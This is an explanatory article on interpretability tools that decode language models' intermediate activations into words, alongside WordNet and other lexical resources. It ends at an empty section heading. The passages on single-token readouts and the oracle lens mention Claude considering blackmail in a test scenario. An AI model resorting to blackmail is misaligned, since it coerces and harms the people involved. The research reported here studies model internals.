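# Visualising intermediate computation in neural networks and linking embeddings to lexical knowledge bases

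## How a network computes in steps, and what a lexical knowledge base contains

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many intermediate steps. Each step produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the numbers represent, and nobody can tell just by looking at them. One line of research displays the intermediate steps as words, recognisable properties or graphs. It belongs mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Another links vectors to dictionaries and similar resources, especially WordNet, an English database of word meanings that lexicographers compiled by hand.

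Both interests predate chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the first to Hinton's 1986 work on concepts that spread over many units of a network. It also describes how Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image network in 2014 and found that early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Most current work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

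### One prompt through a transformer

A transformer given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" first splits it into tokens, the units of text that it reads and predicts. A token may be a word or a piece of one. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside language models, notes that the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". If each of the other six words is one token, the prompt has ten positions.

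The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a table learned in training. (More broadly, an embedding is any learned vector that represents an item, such as a word, a word sense or an image.) A stack of layers revises these vectors, and each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it calculates weights for only that position and earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to the original length.

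Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its result to it. With $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and without a rescaling step called normalisation, a layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After any layer, the vector at a position equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the vector at one layer and position an activation.

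In the Colosseum prompt, the sum at the last position starts from the embedding of "of", which is the same in every sentence. The MLPs never mix positions, so any information about the Colosseum that affects the prediction has to reach that position through attention. The activation at the first of the four pieces of "Colosseum" depends only on that piece and the text before it, so it can reflect the whole word only as a guess.

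Layers do not contribute equally. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures a layer's contribution as the difference between the residual stream before and after it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of these contributions relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers.

After the final layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores $s$ into probabilities:

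$$p_v = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}.$$

A token that scores 2 points higher than another is therefore about 7.4 times as probable. In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the model predicts "Rome" for this prompt. The model makes a prediction at every position, including the one after "The", but only the last prediction continues the text. To produce a longer reply, the program appends the new token to the prompt and runs the model again.

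### Why the vectors in between have no readable form

Each embedding at the start of this process corresponds to a known token, as does each score at the end, but the numbers computed in between have no labels.

We have little reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to have its own meaning, with the 300th number, say, rising whenever the text mentions a building. The layers read from the stream and add to it through matrix multiplication, so an engineer could rotate all the vectors into a new coordinate system, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same output from different numbers. Barez and colleagues describe such a space as having no privileged basis.

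Inside an MLP, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so individual units, or neurons, can be meaningful on their own. Even so, a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network encodes many more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. A feature here is a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable property of the input. Such mixed neurons do not prove the hypothesis because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can occur even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

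An activation also carries several pieces of information at once. For "The Colosseum is in", *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) lists the sentence's language (English), the identity of the landmark, and the fact that the sentence makes a factual statement about a location. A display that prints one word per activation must leave most of this out.

### The linear representation hypothesis

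Many methods for taking an activation apart assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the vector for concept $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that concept when the model processes the input $x$. The Colosseum prompt might have a term for "English text", another for "landmark in Italy", and many more with weights near zero. If this decomposition holds, one can easily measure a concept by projecting the activation onto the concept's direction, $\phi_i^\top h(x)$, and change its strength by adding or subtracting some of $\phi_i$.

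This is the linear representation hypothesis, which remains unproven. The strong version covers all concepts, and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence for the weak version. Linear probes are simple classifiers that recover a property of the input from an activation. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations and the model's behaviour shifts accordingly. The evidence against the strong version includes features that interact nonlinearly and features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

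A plain sum has a further weakness, which Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, illustrate with a network that reverses short number sequences. If the activation for 2, 1, 7 were just the vector for 2 plus the vector for 1 plus the vector for 7, it would be identical to the activation for 2, 7, 1, and the network could not do its job. Sentences raise the same difficulty, since a sum of "actor", "see" and "chef" does not settle who sees whom. Zhang and McCoy's alternative is to combine each item with a vector for its role before adding:

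$$h = f_2 \otimes r_{\text{1st}} + f_1 \otimes r_{\text{2nd}} + f_7 \otimes r_{\text{3rd}},$$

where $\otimes$, the tensor product, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. They trained approximations of this form and put them in place of the real activations of small networks that copy or reverse sequences. The networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For simple sentences in large language models the fit was looser, with the approximations accounting for a little over 60% of the variance in the weakest case. The result is still a sum, so it refines the linear picture more than it overturns it. It does suggest that a bare list of the concepts in an activation can miss how they fit together.

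### What WordNet records

Linking a vector to the word "bank" leaves open which meaning of "bank" is at issue. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2018) describes this problem for older embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one vector whatever the context. The vector for "mouse" has to be close to the vectors for both "rat" and "screen", which pulls those two unrelated words towards each other. A transformer's activations change with context, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans, but neither vector comes with a list of the word's possible meanings.

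A lexical knowledge base supplies that list. *Word Senses and WordNet* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how WordNet organises it. Each meaning of a word is a sense, and words that share a sense form a synset ("synonym set"), WordNet's basic unit. Each synset has a gloss (a short dictionary definition) and links to other synsets. The most important link leads to a hypernym, a more general term, such as "vehicle" for "car".

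"Bank" has ten senses as a noun and eight as a verb. The table lists the noun senses from HyperDic's *bank*, a page of an online dictionary that draws on WordNet, with some glosses shortened.

| Noun sense | Gloss | Words in the synset | Next hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sloping land, especially beside a body of water | bank | slope, incline, side |
| 2 | a financial institution that accepts deposits and channels the money into lending activities | bank, depository financial institution, banking concern, banking company | financial institution |
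| 3 | a long ridge or pile | bank | ridge |
| 4 | similar objects in a row or in tiers | bank | array |
| 5 | a stock held in reserve for future use | bank | reserve, backlog, stockpile |
| 6 | the funds of a gambling house | bank | funds, finances |
| 7 | a slope in the turn of a road or track | bank, cant, camber | slope, incline, side |
| 8 | a container for keeping money at home | bank, savings bank, coin bank, money box | container |
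| 9 | a building where banking takes place | bank, bank building | depository, repository |
| 10 | a flight maneuver in which the aircraft tips sideways | bank | flight maneuver |

As a verb, "bank" can mean to tip sideways, to enclose with a bank, to do business with a bank, to act as banker in a game, to work in banking, to deposit money, to cover a fire with ashes so that it burns slowly, or to have confidence in something. The synset for that last sense also contains "count", "bet", "rely" and "reckon".

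In the underlying file every synset has an identifier, and a hypernym is a pointer to another identifier. Open English Wordnet, a current version of the database, stores the bank building under 02790795-n, with its two member words, a definition, an example sentence and a pointer to synset 03182015-n. A program can follow such pointers upwards until they run out. Jurafsky and Martin print two complete chains, for two senses of "bass":

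- the singer: singer → musician → performer → entertainer → person → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity
- the instrument: musical instrument → device → instrumentality → artifact → whole → object → physical entity → entity

The two senses share a spelling, but their chains do not meet until "whole". Counting the steps along such chains gives a distance between two meanings. Because this distance does not depend on any neural network, researchers can use WordNet as an independent standard for a network's vectors.

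A lexical knowledge base has limits as a standard. The number of senses a word has is partly an editorial decision, and dictionaries tend to split meanings more finely than computing tasks need. Lexicographers also write glosses for people who already know most of the words in them. For example, Jurafsky and Martin quote a dictionary that defines "red" as the colour of blood and "blood" as a red liquid.

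Princeton University's original WordNet has had no downloadable release since 2006, according to *OpenGloss* (2025). Open English Wordnet, which *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* (2025) describes as an open-source derivative, continues its development and now has 120,564 synsets. Its latest edition is dated 31 December 2025, according to the project's *Downloads* page. That edition moved proper nouns into a separate resource, so a program that looks up a name such as "Rome" needs the extended version.

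### BabelNet, ConceptNet and ontologies

BabelNet merges WordNet's synsets with Wikipedia, Wikidata and other sources, and fills each synset with words from many languages. Version 6.0 (November 2026) has 21.5 million synsets and covers 3,086 languages.

ConceptNet links words and phrases instead of synsets, and many of its links record everyday knowledge that a dictionary would leave out, such as what a thing is used for or what it causes. *OpenGloss* reports that ConceptNet has 8 million nodes and 21 million links. Some entries carry a rough sense label, such as *en bank (n, act)* for the flight maneuver. These labels are too coarse to separate senses 1, 3 and 7 in the table, because WordNet files all three under "object".

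A formal ontology describes classes and their relations in logic, so that a program can draw inferences from them. It contains rules such as "for every x, if x is a dog, then x is a mammal", and may add rules about what a dog cannot be, whereas a gloss explains the word to a reader. Ontologies range from small ones for a single subject to general ones such as SUMO, to which researchers have linked WordNet and its counterparts in other languages.

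### Containing, using and understanding

Three questions about any display of a network's states are easy to run together.

Researchers can examine what an activation contains without changing the computation. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's own unembedding to the activation at a middle layer and shows the resulting words. However, the model may not use all the information an activation contains. The activation at the end of the Colosseum prompt may well encode that the text is in English, but that alone would not show that the choice of "Rome" depends on it.

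To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something and watch the output, as in activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The result can differ from what a layer's top-ranked words suggest. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top words.

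Only a study of readers can show what they understand from a display, however accurate the display is. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on the logit lens for thirteen philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. Logit lens results are usually shown as a heatmap, a grid of coloured cells, and ten of the thirteen described themselves as slightly familiar with heatmaps or not familiar at all. Participants also found it confusing that the model predicts a next token at every position of the prompt and not just at the end.

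## Reading a model's middle layers as words: what the methods calculate

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all apply a model's own unembedding to activations from before the last layer. The logit lens applies it directly, the tuned lens first applies a correction learned from examples, and the Jacobian lens first applies a correction calculated from derivatives.

### The logit lens

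A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using the model GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the running sum in the residual stream. The final vector at a position equals the activation $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add. If $F_k$ is the addition from layer $k$, the model's own prediction is

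$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)\Big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, and norm is a rescaling step. Setting the sum to zero gives the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The readout at layer 10 is thus the prediction the model would make if every layer after the tenth added nothing.

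In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens, each vector has two numbers, and there is no normalisation. The unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "Rome", (0, 2) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "the". A token's score is calculated by multiplying its row by the activation, number by number, and adding the results. The activation (1, 0) gives scores of 2 for "Rome", 0 for "Paris" and 1 for "the", which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

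If an early layer uses the vector (0, 1) to store the same content, and later layers add (1, −1) to it, the model still ends at (1, 0) and predicts Rome. But the logit lens, applied to the early activation, gives Paris a probability of 0.67. The model has made no mistake; the lens gives this result because it uses the last layer's coordinates to interpret an early vector.

The severity of this problem varies between models. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it worked poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried a variant that skips all the later layers except the last. This helped only partly, and on one passage it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32.

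### The logit lens as the first term of a series

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, place the logit lens in a more general scheme based on Taylor series. A Taylor series approximates a function near a chosen point by starting with its value there, then adding a correction for its slope, then one for its curvature, and so on. Let $D$ be the decoder, meaning normalisation followed by the unembedding. Expanding it around the middle-layer activation gives

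$$D(h_L) \approx D(h_\ell) + D'(h_\ell)(h_L - h_\ell) + \dots$$

The logit lens keeps only the first term. In the miniature example, that term gives scores of 0, 2 and 1 for Rome, Paris and "the". The next term adds 2, −2 and 0, which gives the correct scores of 2, 0 and 1.

The logit lens becomes reliable near the end of a model because the terms it drops shrink as $h_\ell$ approaches $h_L$. This doesn't explain why a middle layer would show sensible words, which requires the network to have already stored some content in roughly the directions that the unembedding uses. Such content can persist from layer to layer because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, but the architecture doesn't force the network to use those directions.

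Keeping the slope term gave more meaningful readouts on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the plain logit lens does badly. But the slope term contains $h_L$, the finished vector, so the improved readout partly reflects computation that happens after layer $\ell$. Chen and colleagues present their expansions as ways of rewriting the computation for inspection, and they note that the remaining error need not vanish as more terms are added.

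They also built a version that splits the final prediction into contributions from separate layers. For a sentence fragment about the Transformer architecture, the contributions added up to scores with a cosine similarity of 0.993 to the model's own scores (1 means the same direction). The top token matched at every position.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues identify two reasons why the logit lens goes wrong. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, in which case zero is a poor stand-in for their work. The directions along which activations vary also drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens deals with the first problem by adding a learned vector $b_\ell$, and with the second by multiplying by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

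$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Training keeps the model frozen, starts from the plain logit lens, and adjusts the pair until the readout is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and needed no human labels. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

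The tuned lens predicted the text's actual next words better than the logit lens in every model family tested. A tuned lens can also work on some modified versions of the model it was trained on. One trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA 13B, with performance dropping by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the correction instead of fitting it. Their starting point is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per small change in one number of the earlier activation. The procedure has four steps:

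1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and store the activations at every layer.
2. Work backwards from the final vectors to find how a small change to an activation would alter the final vector at the same position and at every later one.
3. Average these slopes over positions and passages, which leaves one square matrix $J_\ell$ per layer.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$, apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and sort the tokens by score.

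In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; t,\; u \ge t}{\mathrm{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_L(u)}{\partial h_\ell(t)}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)),$$

where $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation at position $t$, and $h_L(u)$ is the final vector at the same or a later position $u$.

In the miniature example, the later layers swap the two numbers of the vector. The slopes are then the same for every prompt, and the average is

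$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The readout is Rome at 0.67 again. The logit lens is the special case in which $J$ leaves every vector unchanged.

The slopes for a single prompt reflect both the model's general readiness to say a word and its particular use of that word in that prompt. Averaging over many passages keeps mostly the general readiness. Including later positions in the average brings in words that the model may need further on. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the token after "Jordan" is "plays", but an activation at "Jordan" that makes "basketball" more likely four words later also counts towards "basketball".

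The method's exact settings matter little. A lens computed from ten passages was already better than the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and using all 1,000 improved it modestly. Gurnee and colleagues measured the slopes to the second-to-last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they used most, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

### Why a slope and a fit give different words

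The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both multiply an activation by a matrix. They would give the same result if the later layers did nothing but multiply by a matrix, but real layers also contain switches, which act only when some quantity passes a threshold.

For example, a model could have two tokens, "Mars" with the unembedding row (2, 0) and "red" with (0, 2). Its early activation is (1, 0) when the text indicates Mars and (0, 0) otherwise. To answer a question about the planet's colour, later layers subtract 1 from the first number and add 1 to the second if the first is above 0.5. The activation (1, 0) therefore becomes (0, 1), and the model outputs "red".

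A small change to the early activation never crosses the threshold, because the first number is always 0 or 1. The change passes through to the end unaltered, so the average slope matrix leaves the activation as it is and the Jacobian lens decodes (1, 0) as "Mars". The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final prediction, so it learns to turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), which it decodes as "red". A fitted lens includes whatever later layers usually add to such an activation, even when something else causes the addition. The difference is less clear-cut in actual networks, where the Jacobian lens also reflects later layers' computation to the extent that this computation is proportional to the activation.

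Gurnee and colleagues observed the same split in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a two-step prompt with "Mars" as the unstated intermediate and "red" as the answer. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% depth.

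### Reading the grid of layers and positions

A lens produces a ranked list of tokens for each position at each layer. The usual display is a grid with the prompt along one axis and the layers along the other. Each cell shows the top-ranked token, and colour often encodes its probability or rank. Readers can use the grid to see how the readout at one position changes through the layers, or to compare readouts across positions at the same layer.

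*J-Space* (2026), a walk-through on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, follows the last position of the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The logit lens first gives grammatical continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". Words such as "spider" and "legs" appear among its top eight only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top. One needs the idea of spiders to find the number of legs, even though "Spiders" would be an odd continuation of the sentence.

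Because each cell shows only the top-ranked word, the browser tool that Gurnee and colleagues use opens a longer list when the user points at a cell. A second grid shows the rank of any word the user selects. They demonstrate the tool on a request to count to five while introspecting. Claude's reply consists of the count, but the selected words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply, rise in the lists as the count goes on.

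Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers depend on such words by swapping one word's direction for another's, which often changed the answers.

### How the readouts change with depth

The table summarises how the three lenses behave in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with depth given as a percentage of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers, so the boundaries are approximate.

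| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | noise | little more than a fixed guess | noise |
| 38–58% | mostly fragments | expected output | first intermediate concepts |
| 62–92% | intermediate concepts | expected output | intermediate concepts |
| above 92% | next token | next token | next token |

The entry for the tuned lens in the first third is based on a test that removed the added vector $b_\ell$. Without it, the tuned lens's readouts at these depths were nearly identical to those of the logit lens, which shows that the matrix $A_\ell$ has almost no effect there. The tuned lens's better predictions came from $b_\ell$ alone, which is the same for every prompt. The words it produces for early layers can therefore look sensible while containing almost no information about the input.

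The change in the last few layers is easy to see when the model does two things at once. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the top Jacobian-lens word was "orange" over a range of layers. In the final layers it was replaced by "edly", the rest of the word being copied.

Several measurements divide the layers into three ranges at about the same places. In the first third, the scores look close to random, and the top word is mostly unrelated to the top words at neighbouring positions. In the middle, the scores concentrate on a few words, which tend to persist from one position to the next. Near the end, the top words persist less and increasingly match the model's next token.

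All of these measurements use the Jacobian lens, so they cannot distinguish an early layer that has no readable content from one whose content the lens fails to read. In *R-Lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) present evidence that the lens does miss some readable content. They suspected that errors build up as slopes pass backwards through many layers, so they changed three rules of that calculation. *R-Lens* holds each normalisation's scaling factor constant, treats each nonlinear function in an MLP as a fixed multiplier, and splits credit evenly between two branches that an MLP multiplies together. These changes do not affect the model's output.

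At the word "Jordan", "basketball" appeared in the R-lens readout from layer 4, but in the Jacobian lens readout only from layer 20. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14. The R-lens ranked the relevant words in the top ten more often than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested, and its lead grew with model size. Many of its other early readouts are closely related to the current word, such as "fifth" after "fourth". The first layers therefore contain more readable content than the Jacobian lens shows, though much of it is less abstract than the content of the middle layers.

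### Which lens does best depends on the test

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that each call for a known intermediate word absent from both the prompt and the answer. The sets covered two-step facts, questions in other languages, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and short passages that evoke an unnamed idea. They counted how often the word came near the top of the readout at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens for two-step facts and unnamed ideas and a substantial lead for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it almost never ranked the word near the top for rhymes and unnamed ideas, where the next token at the chosen position is only a line break or a full stop.

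The order reverses when the test is agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens agrees best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding when the model's next-word prediction settles, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding intermediate steps that don't appear in the model's output. The logit lens requires no preparation, and Gurnee and colleagues still call it very useful in practice.

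The advantage of the Jacobian lens may not extend to small, old models. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication, compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer, it did better by a single rank (221 against 220). More data and four other checks did not reverse the result. Because nostalgebraist devised the logit lens for GPT-2, that lens may need less correction there than on most other models.

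### What a ranked list of tokens misses

The percentages in a grid are a poor guide to the model's confidence. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities for each token over a large body of text and compared them with the averages of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a model with 160 million parameters and a related one with 12 billion differed by 0.0068 bits. The logit lens is consistently biased towards some tokens, so a percentage may rise across layers because the bias is shrinking rather than because the model is becoming more confident. The tuned lens has much less of this bias. Jacobian-lens scores are useful mainly for ranking tokens, because the method isn't designed to match the model's output probabilities.

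All three lenses can show only single tokens. When Claude considered blackmail in a test scenario, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext", the openings of "blackmail" and "extortion". The closest it could get to "photosynthesis" was "phot". A specialist may guess the rest, but "black" could also be the start of "black hole". Conversely, several entries in one list may be variants of the same word.

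The vocabulary also favours some languages and scripts. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on models converting words from one script to another. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, its layers from about 20 to 40 showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in Latin letters before the Devanagari characters appeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, they counted how often such Latin pieces ranked first with a probability above 0.1. Over 130 Malayalam words, the pieces appeared at a noticeable rate for all five target scripts, which included Arabic, Telugu and Greek. Earlier work they cite found English words in the middle layers of models processing other languages, and found that models built for Japanese alternated between Japanese and English.

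Some of this probably reflects how the models work, since Gurgurov and colleagues found the same asymmetry between Latin and other scripts when they changed the activations directly. But the tokenizer also limits what a lens can show. Llama 3's tokenizer breaks Devanagari characters into pieces smaller than a letter, so a Hindi word in a middle layer would appear as fragments. English readouts alone are therefore weak evidence that a model works in English. The preference can also be reversed. In an example from Blank and colleagues, the R-lens showed the Chinese for "of colour" after the English word "color".

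Much of an activation does not appear in the list. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 word directions are active at a typical position in the middle layers. Together these account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The rest includes properties that the model uses even though their names rank low in the list. For instance, a past-tense sentence strongly activated a detector for tense, but the word "past" was far down the ranking.

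### Readouts longer than one token

Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" is not enough to represent a longer term like "black hole", because "hole black" would get the same vector. In 2026 researchers proposed several other ways to find a direction for a whole phrase.

Gurnee and colleagues' template lens builds one from examples. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. The average activation at the end of these passages, $\mu_w$, becomes a direction for the word $w$:

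$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the other words. The matrix in front, built from the covariance $\Sigma$ of all the activations plus a small stabilising term, reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the word. This lens identified "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. It did about equally well on words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words. But because it is trained on what the model is about to output, it sometimes shows the eventual answer too early, as the tuned lens does. It also needs a word list in advance and a few hundred runs of the model per word.

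The oracle lens does not need a list because it trains additional models to propose phrases. In the blackmail scenario it produced "blackmail him by revealing", which is much more informative than "black". It is one of the trained describers, whose fluent output raises questions about accuracy that a ranked list does not.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which needs neither the fixed list nor the extra training. In the first of its two stages, the model receives the prompt together with high-ranking fragments and completes them into candidate phrases. For example, given a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, Llama-3.1-8B has to get from "black hole" to "event horizon". The Jacobian lens shows "black" at rank 8 in layer 24, so "black" is one of the fragments the model receives.

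The second stage checks each candidate against the activation. The model reads an instruction to remember the candidate, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Because that sentence never changes, differences in the activations over it come from the candidate. The method subtracts the usual background from these activations and averages them into a vector for the candidate. It then translates the vector to the layer being studied and measures how closely its direction matches that of the original activation. In this example, "black hole" was the closest match.

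Gong and colleagues tested the scoring on 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word in two, such as "air" and "port", built a vector from the pieces, and looked for the closest match among the Jacobian lens directions for the 500 whole words. The closest match was the right word in at least 98% of cases in all five models, compared with at most 67% for simple methods such as averaging the pieces.

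Finding unspoken phrases in 2,400 fill-in prompts was harder. The expected phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases when the fragments came from the Jacobian lens, 54.5% when they came from the R-lens, and 21.7% with the template lens. Most of that gap came from differences in which phrases were available to rank. Even an enlarged template list of 38,400 entries contained only about a quarter of the expected phrases. When the expected phrase was supplied, the template lens ranked it in the top ten in 67.5% to 80.8% of cases, depending on the model, and Concept Lens did so in 80.2% to 98.8%.

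The first stage uses the prompt as well as the activation, so a plausible phrase may come from the prompt alone. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and substituted an activation from a different prompt, the ranking shifted towards that prompt's concept, so the final order does depend on the activation. Their method is also faster to prepare. For a 27-billion-parameter model with an existing lens, preparation takes about 0.1 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The template lens takes 20 to 30 hours and at least $1,500 in fees, and the oracle lens takes an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a single layer.

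The scores on the fill-in prompts depend on the assumption that a model that answers "event horizon" represents "black hole" while computing that answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, so some apparent misses may be phrases that the model never represented.

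## Intervention experiments: whether the model uses what the display shows

A middle layer's readout can show an accurate word that the model doesn't use for its task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The Jacobian lens showed the language's name about equally often across four tasks given to Claude Sonnet 4.5: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the text, and saying whether the text switched languages partway through.

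The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked about a Spanish passage, Claude now answered that its language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in that language. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The model evidently has another record of the language that it uses when writing.

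Claude can also continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right column while no number appears in the readout. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties does not move the line break. If the prompt asks for the line's length, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the general method for such tests. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, use it to find where a model keeps the number of times a letter occurs in a word. One of their pairs of prompts works like this:

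1. In the source run, the model reads "The number of a's in apple is", and the researchers save its activations. The right answer is 1.
2. In the target run, the model reads "The number of p's in apple is". The researchers record how strongly it prefers 1, which is now the wrong answer.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the second prompt again, but at one layer and position the researchers overwrite its activation with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual.
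4. They measure how far the output has moved towards the source run's answer, then repeat the procedure for other layers and positions.

The measure of preference, $\Delta$, is the score of the source answer minus the average score of its two strongest competitors. The effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

$$P_{\text{restored}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

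If $\Delta$ is 3 in the source run, −1 in the target run and 1 in the patched run, the patch closes half the gap. A fraction of 0 means the patch left $\Delta$ unchanged, and a negative fraction means it pushed the output away from the source answer.

A large change shows that the copied activation carries information that differs between the prompts and that later layers can use. It doesn't identify that information, because the patch copies the whole vector, but the choice of prompts narrows the possibilities. Both prompts above contain "apple", so a change must come from the letter in question, not the word. Both are also in English, so this pair can't test whether the model uses the language of the text.

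An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The activation may lack the information, another position may hold a copy, or later layers may rebuild what the researchers removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found rebuilding in Ouro-2.6B, a looped transformer that sends its activations through the same 48 layers four times. Wang and Reid removed the direction for a concept the answer depended on, during the second pass only, and all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they removed ten directions at each position instead of one, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct.

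### Exchanging two words with the Jacobian lens

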